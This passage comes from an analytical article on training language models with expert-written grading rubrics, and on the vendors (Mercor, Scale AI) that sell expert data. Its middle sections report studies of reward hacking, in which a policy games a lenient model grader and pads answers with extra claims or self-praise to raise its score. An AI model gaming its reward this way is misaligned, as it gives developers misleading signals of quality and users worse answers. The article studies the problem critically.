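| Recommends 150 mEq and explains why, without the formula | 0.63 | +0.35 |
| Applies the formula and recommends all 780 mEq | 0.37 | −0.35 |
| Meets none of the criteria | 0 | −1.37 |

The third answer makes the mistake that the reference answer warns against, yet it scores higher than an answer with nothing useful in it. If a physician added a criterion worth −1 for recommending the full dose at once, both answers would score 0.

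However important a criterion is, it affects the update only if some of the sampled answers in the group meet it and others don't.

### Differences from a learned reward model

| | Learned reward model | Rubric and grader |
|---|---|---|
| What the expert supplies | Choices between answers to a sample of prompts | Criteria and weights for each training prompt |
| Where errors enter | Wrong labels, and wrong scores for unfamiliar answers | Wrong or missing criteria, badly chosen weights, and wrong verdicts by the grader |
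| What the policy can exploit | Features that often went with winning answers, such as length | Anything the criteria leave out, and wording that the grader accepts too easily |

A rubric makes up for gaps in a grader's knowledge more directly than a preference label does. The grader doesn't need to know that 150 mEq is a sensible dose, because the criterion gives the number. A developer can also read a bad criterion and fix it, whereas a reward model's bias towards long answers is hidden in its parameters.

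However, a wrong criterion rewards the same mistake on every attempt, like the wrong answer keys that Zhu and Kang studied. The damage is mostly limited to one prompt, unless the rubric writer repeats the mistake. As with HealthBench, the writer also settles any professional disagreement before training starts.

### Rubrics as Rewards: medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells expert data, including rubrics, to AI developers. In their main experiments, language models wrote the rubrics instead of experts. GPT-4o wrote them for 20,166 medical questions and o3-mini for 20,625 science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric. Both models received a reference answer to each question as a substitute for an expert's guidance.

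The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and used GPT-4o-mini to assign rewards. They compared five kinds of reward:

- a rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric
- a rating from 1 to 10 by comparison with the reference answer
- four generic criteria, such as being concise, applied to every question
- a weighted sum of the question's own criteria
- a rating from 1 to 10 by a grader that sees the question's own criteria

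The last of these did best overall. It improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, compared with ratings without a rubric. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 26.2% would count as 31%. Its advantage over ratings based on the reference answer was small. Generic criteria did worse than specific ones. *APTER* (2026) found the same, with HealthBench scores of 47.84 for five generic criteria and 50.54 for question-specific rubrics.

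GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench test answers, which weakens the HealthBench result. If it scores a certain kind of answer too highly, the policy learns to write such answers, and their test scores are inflated too. GPQA-Diamond mostly avoids this problem because its questions have fixed answers.

The published examples also show what can go wrong when no subject expert checks a rubric. One chemistry question is about "immulcifiers", which seems to be a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The rubric repeats the word and gives 4 points for explaining how these substances change solubility. A chemist would probably have corrected or dropped the question.

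The bicarbonate rubric has a subtler fault. In the weighted sum, the researchers give 0.9 points for each "pitfall" criterion an answer meets, assuming that pitfalls describe good behaviour, such as avoiding misinformation. But the pitfall in this rubric begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", so, taken literally, it rewards an answer for leaving out the warning. Faults like this may help explain why the weighted sum did worse than the overall rating, and why removing pitfalls in a later test left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues explain the unchanged score differently, saying that anticipating a model's likely mistakes takes human expertise.

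### Expert and model rubrics on the same prompts

Gunjal and colleagues also used about 3,500 HealthBench conversations to compare physicians' rubrics with rubrics written by o3-mini. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025), from Scale AI, made a similar comparison on science problems. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang et al., 2026), from the Chinese technology company Ant Group, compared rubrics drafted by GPT-5.1 with the same rubrics after physicians edited them. Each group trained a policy on both kinds of rubric.

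| Experiment | Test | Before training | Model-written rubrics | Expert-written or expert-edited rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal | HealthBench (1,000 conversations) | | 32.0 without reference answers, 35.9 with them | 34.8 |
| Rezaei | Held-out problems with expert rubrics | 33.6 | 37.1 | 39.2 |
| Rezaei | GPQA-Diamond | 34.7 | 36.6 | 36.2 |
| Lyu | HealthBench | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 |
| Lyu | Medical reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 |
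| Lyu | Medical safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 |

In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, the physicians' rubrics came second, 1.1 points behind o3-mini's. That gap is probably noise, because another table in the paper lists 37.2% instead of 35.9% for what looks like the same setup. The reference answer made a clearer difference. Without one, o3-mini's rubrics gave 32.0%, barely above the 31.7% from rating answers against the reference with no rubric. GPT-4o's rubrics gave 34.2% without references, though with somewhat more training data.

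The 35.9% suggests that physicians can contribute by writing good answers and leaving the rubrics to a model. It doesn't show that a developer can do without physicians, because HealthBench's reference answers come from experts. Training a policy to imitate those answers directly gave only 20.4%, so they were much more useful as a basis for rubrics than as text to copy.

Rezaei and colleagues had experts in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics write rubrics for 1,864 training problems, then compared models trained on those rubrics with models trained on rubrics written by o3-mini. They repeated the comparison on 1,500 general prompts, with ordinary raters writing the human rubrics. Across the two experiments, models trained on human-written rubrics scored higher on seven of nine measures, but the largest gaps appeared mainly on tests that favour them. The held-out problems are graded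 with rubrics written under the same rules as the human training rubrics, so a model trained on o3-mini's rubrics is at a disadvantage. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the models trained on human rubrics led by 46.4% to 39.5%, but they trailed by 28.0% to 28.2% after a correction for answer length, so longer answers may account for much of that lead.

The best results came from combining human rubrics with criteria that o3-mini wrote during training. The model compared the current policy's answers with those of an earlier version and turned differences that the human rubric didn't cover into about eight new criteria per prompt. These can catch habits that nobody foresaw, such as answers that praise themselves to impress the grader. Adding them raised the score on the expert problems from 39.2 to 41.5, about the same gain as from replacing o3-mini's original rubrics with experts'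 rubrics. The GPQA-Diamond score rose to 38.1.

Lyu and colleagues provide the best evidence that physicians' edits to rubrics help. They took 7,034 medical prompts, each with two answers, from public preference data, and three physicians chose the better answer in each pair. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric from the majority choice. One physician suggested changes and a second audited them, with up to three rounds if they disagreed. The edits raised the HealthBench score by 4.1 points and the reasoning score by 6.9.

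However, the safety score fell by 3.6 points, even though Lyu and colleagues say the edits made safety-critical behaviour more consistent. They report no margins of error, so the fall and some of the gains could be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out part of the physicians' contribution, because the unedited drafts already drew on their choices.

The physicians spent only 632 hours on the editing, or about 5.4 minutes per prompt, apparently including the three choices and at least two reviews. More time might have produced better rubrics. Their choices also give another measure of the gap between lay and expert judgment. All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of pairs, so two physicians agreed on about 70% on average. They agreed with the original users' choices on only 60% to 64%.

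Experts may not need to edit every rubric. Lyu and colleagues worked with physicians to condense the edited rubrics into 119 reusable principles, and had GPT-5.1 turn the relevant ones into criteria for each question. A model trained with these rubrics on the same 7,034 questions scored 51.1 on HealthBench, level with training on the physician-edited ones. Adding another 16,872 questions, with rubrics written from the same principles, raised the score to 52.9. *Health-SCORE* (2026) also derives reusable criteria from human-written rubrics and describes them as an effective alternative for training.

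Scale AI has a commercial interest in human-written rubrics, which makes Rezaei and colleagues' result less independent than Lyu and colleagues'. Gunjal and colleagues' result runs against that interest, since it suggests that customers could buy fewer rubrics. Both Scale AI studies relied on o3-mini, which newer models have long overtaken. How a model is used to write rubrics also matters, as well as which model is used. In *Rubricon* (2026), two sets of model-written rubrics for the same HealthBench prompts led to different scores on the physicians' criteria at every stage of training.

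### Larger gaps in grading than in training

Human rubric writers can look more valuable in studies that measure only how well a rubric supports grading. In *RubricBench* (2026), models judged answers about 26 points more accurately with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they had written themselves, and the gain was similar for weak and strong models. The training experiments, by contrast, found differences of a few points.

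One possible reason is that a training reward can be wrong about many individual answers and still push the policy in a useful direction on average, while a grader that has to choose between two answers is judged on each choice. The studies also use different tasks and scores, so their point differences aren't directly comparable.

*RubricRAG* (2026) compared the text of model-written and human-written rubrics and found that the model-written ones missed much of the clinical detail in HealthBench's human-written criteria. This doesn't show which rubrics train better models, because rubrics with different criteria can reward the same answers. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated rubrics for tasks such as using websites, giving expert-designed rubrics between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5 and model-written ones between 4.1 and 4.3. The model-written rubrics fell short mainly on unusual situations,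 such as a website demanding a CAPTCHA.

### Grader errors and missing criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, another Scale AI study, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated mistakes by the grader from gaps in the rubric. They trained a small model on medical and science prompts with model-written rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models then graded the same answers against the same criteria.

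When GPT-4o-mini was the grader, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. The researchers regularly checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly judged the policy to have met. In medicine, all three panel models rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common mistake, 32.9% of the total, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several requirements.

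Even with a better grader, training improved answers by the rubric's criteria but made them worse overall in the panel's judgment. The panel models compared medical answers from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B against answers from the original model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

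The rubrics help explain this pattern, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding something or on the grader checking that a claim was true. During training, answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. They also didn't have people judge the answers' overall quality, so the panel could be wrong. But model graders usually favour longer answers, which makes the panel's preference for the shorter original answers more convincing.

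This result also casts some doubt on the HealthBench gains reported above. The policy trained with the better grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment kept improving on HealthBench even though the panel thought its answers had become worse overall. Rubric scores alone therefore can't establish that expert rubrics produce better answers. Lyu and colleagues do have some evidence beyond HealthBench. Physicians' edits also raised scores on the hard prompts in Arena-Hard, a general test that doesn't use medical rubrics, from 34.9 to 39.7.

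The physician-written rubrics in HealthBench put 22.5% of their weight on what to avoid, more than the model-written rubrics did. No one has tested whether training on physicians' rubrics would prevent the decline in overall quality.

### What professionals write

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), Scale AI had 182 professionals write 1,100 tasks in law and finance, with 19,356 criteria. The lawyers held law degrees. The finance experts had a master's degree, the CFA qualification for investment professionals or at least six years' experience. Many tasks came from questions that the professionals or their clients had faced at work.

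The professionals weighted the criteria from −10 to +10, the same scale as HealthBench. An answer gains at least 8 points for each essential element and loses at least 8 for each severe error. One negative criterion penalises an answer for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code when it is irrelevant to the question, which discourages the kind of padding that Mahmoud and colleagues saw. Each criterion must also contain only one requirement, which should prevent the most common grader mistake in their experiment.

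A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric, and software checked whether it followed the rules. Scale AI also inspected a random sample by hand. Finally, an independent expert reviewed every criterion and accepted 93.9% as valid. Since rubrics average 17.6 criteria, that leaves about one disputed criterion per rubric. This last check can't show whether a rubric is missing something important, because the expert judged only the criteria already in it.

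Agreement was lower when experts applied the criteria. On 101 tasks, two experts who graded the same answers had a kappa of 0.589. As in HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as closely as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.605.

For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA paid an expert feedback vendor, which the paper doesn't name, for 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Each task calls for a report of several pages and took its writer 10 to 20 hours. The writers weren't allowed to use language models. In one task, a banker wants a memo on how an international vaccine fund raises money on capital markets. One grading criterion requires the memo to state that breaching the fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating.

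Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Wang and colleagues cite this as a sign of high standards, but it also suggests that professionals' first drafts are often flawed. A buyer of unreviewed rubrics could be paying for many faulty criteria.

Graders agreed much more than in PRBench, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.912 when two more experts regraded 1,127 verdicts. This may be because the criteria are easy to check, judging by samples such as whether a memo states a particular fact about a liquidity policy, and because only 3% of them concern style. Precise criteria like these make graders more consistent, but most of them reward including a statement, so a model trained on them could still earn points by adding claims.

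## Mercor and the market for expert feedback

Few AI developers employ bankers and chemists who can spend 10 to 20 hours on a single task, so they buy this work from expert feedback vendors, as NVIDIA did for ProfBench. Mercor, a San Francisco company, is one of the largest. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 as a jobs platform that used AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology companies. AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data, and supplying them became its main business. The Information reported in July 2026 that Mercor had told potential investors its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

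### How a project runs

A project often starts with a weakness in a model. For example, a developer finds that its model is poor at chemistry and pays a vendor to find chemists, a pattern that people across the industry described for Josh Dzieza's 2026 feature in The Verge.

Mercor recruits through LinkedIn posts and referral bonuses. Applicants talk on camera with an AI interviewer about their résumés. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors, describes a structured 20-minute interview. Mercor says it also has a small percentage of applicants share their screens to show their work, according to a January 2026 Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. People who accept an offer sign a contract, undergo a background check and install time-tracking software.

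One worker in Dzieza's feature, a former journalist with the pseudonym Katya, joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already working. They wrote prompts, the ideal answer to each prompt and a checklist that defined the ideal answer. Each task took several hours and then went to other workers for review. Nobody told Katya which company was buying the work or what it was for. Such secrecy is standard in the industry and probably lowers the quality of the work somewhat. HealthBench's physicians disagreed more when a conversation lacked context, and a rubric writer who doesn't know whether a model will serve patients or doctors also lacks context and has to guess.

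Katya's project stopped after two days, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Some of these interruptions come from the way developers buy data. After the vendor delivers a batch, work pauses while the developer checks how the data affects its model. The developer may then order more, ask for only organic chemists, or switch to another vendor. If new instructions make each task slower, the vendor's price estimate turns out too low, and the vendor cuts pay or pushes people to work faster.

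Most of Mercor's contracts pay by the hour. According to Mercor's help pages, experts must record all work, including meetings and training, with its time-tracking software. Mercor reviews the logs after each week ends and pays the following Wednesday. Customers pay Mercor for the data, and a large part of that money goes to the experts. Mercor keeps a flat percentage, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

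### What developers buy

| Product | What the expert does | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and comparisons | Judges a model's answers, such as its attempts at news articles | Training a reward model or checking a finished model |
| Rubrics | Writes the criteria for a good answer | Grading answers in training or in a test |
| Reference answers | Writes the ideal answer | Text to imitate, or a basis for a rubric |
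| Reasoning traces | Explains each step towards the ideal answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking | Text to imitate |
| "Stumpers" | Finds requests that the model fails | Hard tasks for training or testing |
| Training environments | Creates the documents, emails and calendars of an imaginary company | A place for AI agents to practise office work |

Building the environments takes the most people. In Dzieza's account, a team of consultants or lawyers produces a hundred or more documents for an invented project, such as a mining company's plan to enter the data-centre business. One worker described several 16-hour days of this work. A second team then looks for tasks in the invented company that a model can't do, and writes rubrics and reference answers for them. In 2026 Mercor also bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents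 to practise on, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) by Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive and co-founder.

Rubrics are in demand because few professions have anything like a programmer's automated tests. The Conversations with Tyler episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* discusses why AI developers need rubrics more than raw text.

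A developer could produce some of this itself. Language models can draft rubrics and reference answers, and building copies of office software is ordinary engineering. But the developer lacks knowledge that professionals have never published, such as what a partner at a law firm would send back for correction. It also lacks a way to find several hundred chemists within days and stop paying them when the batch is done. Supplying experts on demand is a convenience, but it may explain as much of Mercor's business as access to their unpublished knowledge.

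Buying unpublished knowledge is legally risky. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reports that most of Mercor's contractors used to work for law firms, investment banks and other secretive employers. Foody said that Mercor tells contractors not to upload documents from former workplaces, but acknowledged that some might. A buyer would find it hard to tell whether slides for an imaginary mining company were copied from a real one.

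### Counting the experts

Published counts of Mercor's experts differ by a factor of more than 150.

| Count | Source | What it seems to cover |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 million | Foody, November 2026 | Everyone in Mercor's "network" |
| 300,000 | Sacra, undated | The "talent pool" |
| Over 30,000 | The Wall Street Journal, January 2026 | Contractors hired during 2025 |
| About 30,000 | Dzieza, 2026 | People working in a given week, according to Mercor |

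Foody writes that the five million are "getting paid", but they can't all be paid in an ordinary month. Mercor's sales in its latest month were $250 million, so five million people would have received at most $50 each on average, even if Mercor had kept nothing. The figure probably counts people who have signed up. Bianet reports that Mercor claims to accept 1% to 2% of its talent pool, which would be 50,000 to 100,000 people if the pool is five million.

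The two figures of 30,000 measure different things and are hard to reconcile. If Mercor hired 30,000 people over a year and many projects ended within weeks, far fewer should have been working at any one time, unless many had joined earlier. One figure may be an imprecise restatement of the other.

"Active" also doesn't mean full-time. Sacra's *Mercor shifting from marketplace to infrastructure* puts payouts to contractors at over $1.5 million a day and active contractors at over 30,000. That is about $50 per person per day, or $350 a week. At $45 an hour, it would pay for less than eight hours' work. (The estimate is rough because both figures are lower bounds.)

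### Advertised pay and actual earnings

| Work | Hourly rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | $400 | October 2026 |
| Dermatologist | Up to $250 | January 2026 |
| Poet | Up to $150 | January 2026 |
| Video editor | Up to $45 | January 2026 |
| Tagging Instagram videos for Meta | $21, later $16 | March 2026 |

The highest rate comes from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which attributes it to recruiters' advertisements but doesn't link it to Mercor. In November 2025, The San Francisco Standard's *San Francisco’s youngest billionaires are betting on a new kind of job* (2025) put the top of Mercor's range at $200. Top rates have probably risen, though the two articles may cover different kinds of work.

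Advertised rates are a poor guide to income, because contractors earn nothing while they wait for tasks. Some do well, including a playwright who told Dzieza of earning $10,000 a month. Others found that pay fell as the work became harder. Katya's third project resembled her first but paid $8 an hour less, and she also had to find prompts that the model failed, with no extra time.

The clearest pay cut was on the Instagram work. About 5,000 people were tagging videos for Meta at $21 an hour when Mercor ended the project in November 2025 and invited them to a new one at $16. Workers found the new project was the same job. Wilkins also reported in *Short Changed* that Mercor was scrapping thousands of contracts and restarting the work at lower rates. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people expecting a full-time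 job.

Pay cuts can affect the data as well as the workers. People with better options usually leave first, and in a pool of experts they may also be the most skilled. New recruits have to learn the guidelines, so they may apply different standards from those used in earlier batches.

### What screening and monitoring can detect

Mercor's acceptance rate of 1% to 2% partly reflects how many people apply. The company pays for referrals and spends very little on each AI interview, so it has no reason to limit applications. The rate would be just as low if Mercor picked the same number of people at random, so it doesn't show that the selection is demanding.

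A degree and a good interview are evidence that someone knows chemistry, but a vendor has to check the work itself to find out whether that person reads the fortieth answer as carefully as the first, or would give the same score again next week. It can repeat some items, mix in items with known answers, or have two experts do the same task independently. Scale AI and NVIDIA published figures of this kind for PRBench and ProfBench, and a buyer of Mercor's data could reasonably ask for the same.

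Mercor's monitoring software, Insightful, tracks what contractors do on their computers to the second and prompts them to confirm that they are working if they stop typing for a few minutes. Mercor may deduct time that the software classes as unproductive. This system can make a contractor who reads slowly and carefully look less productive than one who quickly types a poor critique.

The software is also supposed to stop contractors from using AI to critique AI output. A Mercor spokeswoman acknowledged to the Wall Street Journal that some had been caught doing this. She did not say how many, and the ones Mercor catches are presumably the least careful.

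Time limits give contractors a reason to use chatbots for their work. A retail expert told Dzieza that her target time for one task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. The task was to write requests for business dashboards that a model would fail to build. She turned off Insightful, the tracking software, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her prompt harder, and then had another chatbot make it sound more human. The log would have reflected her speed but not her use of chatbots.

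Another contractor, a television producer whom Dzieza calls Chris, stopped the clock when he went over the time limit and finished the task without pay. This may improve the quality of that task, but it misleads whoever sets the limits. If enough people hide their extra hours, a limit of three and a half hours looks achievable, and the next limit may be shorter.

Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed reported growing demands, shorter time limits and falling pay. They are a small and probably unhappy sample, so their accounts don't show how common these problems are across Mercor's projects. Similar problems occur outside Mercor. Bianet interviewed a communications expert at an unnamed broker whose client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task. She then received no pay for tasks that ran over.

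Experts who rush mostly make random mistakes, which a second reviewer has a fair chance of catching. Secretly using a chatbot is worse, because the buyer is paying for an expert's knowledge but receives a model's output. If a physician lets a chatbot edit a model-written rubric, the developer gets none of the benefit that Lyu and colleagues found in physicians' edits, and it could have generated the unedited rubric itself at almost no cost.

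Unclear instructions also make work less consistent. Several professionals complained to Dzieza about inexperienced managers who gave contradictory directions. Chris said that workers who asked for guidance could get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, with the words "Use your judgment." Yasunaga and colleagues' pilot rounds showed that poor guidance can harm the work even when every rater is an expert.

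### Hard tasks and wrong reference answers

Choosing stumpers, tasks that the model appears to fail, also selects for mistakes by experts. A task qualifies if the model's answer differs from the expert's reference answer, which also happens when the model is right and the expert is wrong.

Suppose that a share $e$ of reference answers is wrong and that the model truly fails a share $q$ of tasks. If the model never happens to repeat the expert's mistake, the share of wrong references among the tasks that qualify is

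$$\frac{e}{e + (1-e)\,q}$$

If 5% of reference answers are wrong and the model fails half of all tasks, about 10% of the tasks that appear to stump it have a wrong reference. If the experts' accuracy stays the same but the model improves and fails only 10% of tasks, that share rises to 34%. At a failure rate of 2%, it is 72%.

Models seem to be moving in this direction. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week. By late 2025, he said, he could barely manage one, because the model found the right papers whatever he asked about. In *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, Palazzolo reports the same difficulty among experts working on OpenAI's models.

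Review helps, but it has to be very good. If reviewers remove four in five of the wrong references and keep all the right ones, the share at a 10% failure rate falls from 34% to about 10%. With the same review, the share at a 2% failure rate is still about 34%. These figures are illustrative, since Mercor's real error rates aren't public and experts may make more mistakes on hard tasks than on easy ones. The safest check is to have a second expert solve the task before seeing the first expert's answer, which roughly doubles the cost.

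### Revenue, clients and competitors

On November 10, 2026, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. Investors had valued it at about $10 billion in October 2025, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Foody claimed annualised revenue of $3 billion and more than 100 customers, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*.

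The $3 billion is the latest month's gross revenue multiplied by twelve, and it includes the money that Mercor passes on to experts. The Information's documents show $614 million in gross revenue for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, which puts 2025 at about $360 million. Foody says that other businesses are now driving growth as they begin to test and train their own models, but makers of AI foundation models still supplied about 91% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

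A security breach in the spring showed that this dependence also carries a security risk. Attackers reached Mercor through a tampered version of LiteLLM, an open-source library, and Mercor confirmed that company and user data might be exposed, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that developers' training methods may have leaked too. Meta suspended its work with Mercor. OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary datasets, according to Benzinga.

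A rival could learn from a leaked rubric what a developer wants its model to do and where the model falls short. Leaked test tasks could end up in other models' training data, which would make high scores on them meaningless. Most customers seem to have stayed, since Bianet puts Mercor's annualised revenue at roughly $2 billion by June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier.

Mercor's largest rivals had higher valuations, though the dates differ. NDTV gives about $29 billion for Scale AI in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of it, and cites a Forbes estimate of about $24 billion for Surge AI. Some of Scale AI's customers reportedly left after the Meta deal, which may have helped Mercor. Turing and micro1 were much smaller in 2025. TechCrunch reported valuations of $2.2 billion for Turing in March and $500 million for micro1 in September, but both figures are too old to compare with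 Mercor's latest. Handshake runs a job-search platform for people early in their careers and began connecting them with AI training work in 2025.

Workers often sign up with several of these companies at once, so the vendors are partly selling the same people's time. A developer that switches vendors may get different managers and review procedures but some of the same experts.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the shift towards specialists unusually visible. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that it had laid off about 500 of the generalist "tutors" who helped train its chatbot, Grok. xAI said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. This is good evidence that one developer had come to value specialists more than generalists. It is weaker evidence of demand for vendors, because xAI employed its own tutors. It also doesn't show that specialists made Grok better, and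 a plan to hire ten times as many people is only a plan.

### Mercor's benchmarks and the missing comparison

Mercor also publishes tests of AI models under the name APEX (AI Productivity Index), including tests for accounting and software engineering. *APEX-Agents*, released in January 2026, has 480 tasks written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, set in imaginary companies like those in Dzieza's account. Mercor published the prompts, rubrics and reference outputs, so outsiders can check the quality of this sample of its experts' work, though the data it sells privately may not have gone through the same review.

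Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* measures how much of people's work AI benchmarks cover. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks, including its own, and used a language model to match their prompts to the 18,797 job tasks on a US government list. It counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it. Only 924 tasks, about 5%, met that threshold. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

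Mercor sells tests, so this finding suits its business, and its selection rules contribute to the result. Mercor left out benchmarks in which models answer questions instead of carrying out tasks, which would exclude tests like HealthBench. It also left out benchmarks that leading models have mastered and limited how many it included for each group of occupations. Mercor acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is, and it calls the results provisional. The map is a reasonable guide to where agent tests are scarce, but it doesn't measure whether Mercor's data improves a model.

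High scores on APEX would also be weak evidence of that. A model that does better on APEX after training on tasks that Mercor's experts wrote may only have learned the conventions that Mercor's rubric writers share. Rezaei and colleagues' comparison of rubrics had the same weakness.

Foody's announcement includes no comparison of a model before and after training on Mercor's data. The best public evidence that the data helps is indirect. Developers pause projects to see what a batch does to their models, and several of the best-funded have kept buying. They would be unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on data that had no effect. But the revenue figures don't separate sales of training data from sales of tests, and a developer that fears falling behind may keep buying without knowing which batches helped.

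A convincing trial would train one copy of a model on Mercor's tasks and another on tasks written by a language model, then compare the two on a test that neither Mercor nor the language model helped write. It should also have independent experts judge the answers without a rubric, because Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubric scores can rise while answers get worse. Lyu and colleagues' medical experiment comes closest, but a second physician audited every edit, so its gains may not carry over to contractors working alone against a shrinking time limit.

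## Scale AI: faults in data from experts

Outsiders rarely see what an expert feedback vendor delivers, so they can't check most complaints about quality. More evidence exists about Scale AI. In 2025 journalists obtained internal documents about one of its projects for Google, and other organisations have since audited two public AI benchmarks that Scale helped create.

### Spam in a project for Google

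Scale presented its specialists as a premium alternative to low-paid data labelling, according to *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* (2025), a fiercely critical commentary. The business magazine Inc. obtained documents describing a programme called "Bulba Experts", which was supposed to employ authorities in relevant fields to train Google's AI systems. According to a summary by Futurism, contributors flooded the programme between March 2023 and April 2024 with "spam", the documents' term for gibberish, incorrect information and GPT-generated text.

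Gibberish does little harm, because even a careless reviewer will notice it. Text from a chatbot is harder to catch, and contributors who use the same chatbot may all repeat its mistakes.

Internal documents are stronger evidence than complaints from a few workers. But they describe what contributors submitted, and a vendor can remove spam before delivery, so they don't give an error rate for the data Google received.

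Unqualified people may have got in by using someone else's account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. One advertisement in it shows the dashboard of an account on Outlier, Scale's platform for contractors. A buyer could work under the name of someone who had passed the screening, and a vendor that checks credentials only at sign-up wouldn't notice. Nothing links these sales to the Google project, so this is only a possible explanation.

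### Complaints at Meta

In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to help run Meta Superintelligence Labs. By late August the relationship was deteriorating, according to the TechCrunch report *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI* (Zeff and Temkin, 2025). Some Meta researchers considered Scale's data low quality, though a Meta spokesperson disputed that there was a problem.

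Meta had just bought nearly half of Scale, so Meta's staff had little reason to invent complaints. Still, these are opinions that unnamed people relayed to the press without measurements.

Scale also lost business, but that isn't good evidence about the quality of its data. OpenAI said it was already phasing out its work with Scale before Meta invested, according to Johnivan (2025), *OpenAI Begins ‘Phasing Out’ Scale AI, but It’s Not Because of Meta*. Google paused its work too, and any AI developer might hesitate to show its training plans to a company that a competitor half owns. Scale then laid off hundreds of people, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*.

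In Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, five current and former contractors described pay cuts, long unpaid onboarding and less work, and some contractors were leaving the platform. Those conditions could have made later data worse, but they can't explain the spam in the Google project more than a year earlier.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Public tests allow a more direct check, because anyone can look for errors in them. Scale and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in 2025. It has 2,500 public questions in fields from mathematics to classics, each with one short answer or a set of choices. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the HLE paper in *Nature*. They weren't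 Scale's usual contractors. A question had to pass three stages:

1. Several leading language models tried to answer it. It went forward only if they failed, or if they did worse than random guessing on a multiple-choice question.
2. Between one and three reviewers with graduate degrees gave the contributor feedback.
3. The organizers and expert reviewers chose the final questions.

After the release, Scale AI announced a bounty for finding major errors. The bounty ended in March 2025, and the organizers removed every correctly reported error. Models scored about the same on the cleaned version as on the earlier one, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025).

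Many errors apparently survived. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, published a review of HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used independent experts and an AI agent called Crow, which searched the scientific literature for evidence about each answer. According to Ríos's (2025) summary in *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam*, published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a more exact figure for the contradicted answers of 29%, or about 93 questions. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set.

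An answer that contradicts a paper can be correct, because the paper may be mistaken or describe different conditions. HLE also accepted answers based on unpublished research, which a literature search can't confirm.

The organizers responded with lower estimates. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) estimates that experts disagreed with the official answers to 15.4% of the public questions. For a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18% when several reviewers considered each question. It rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

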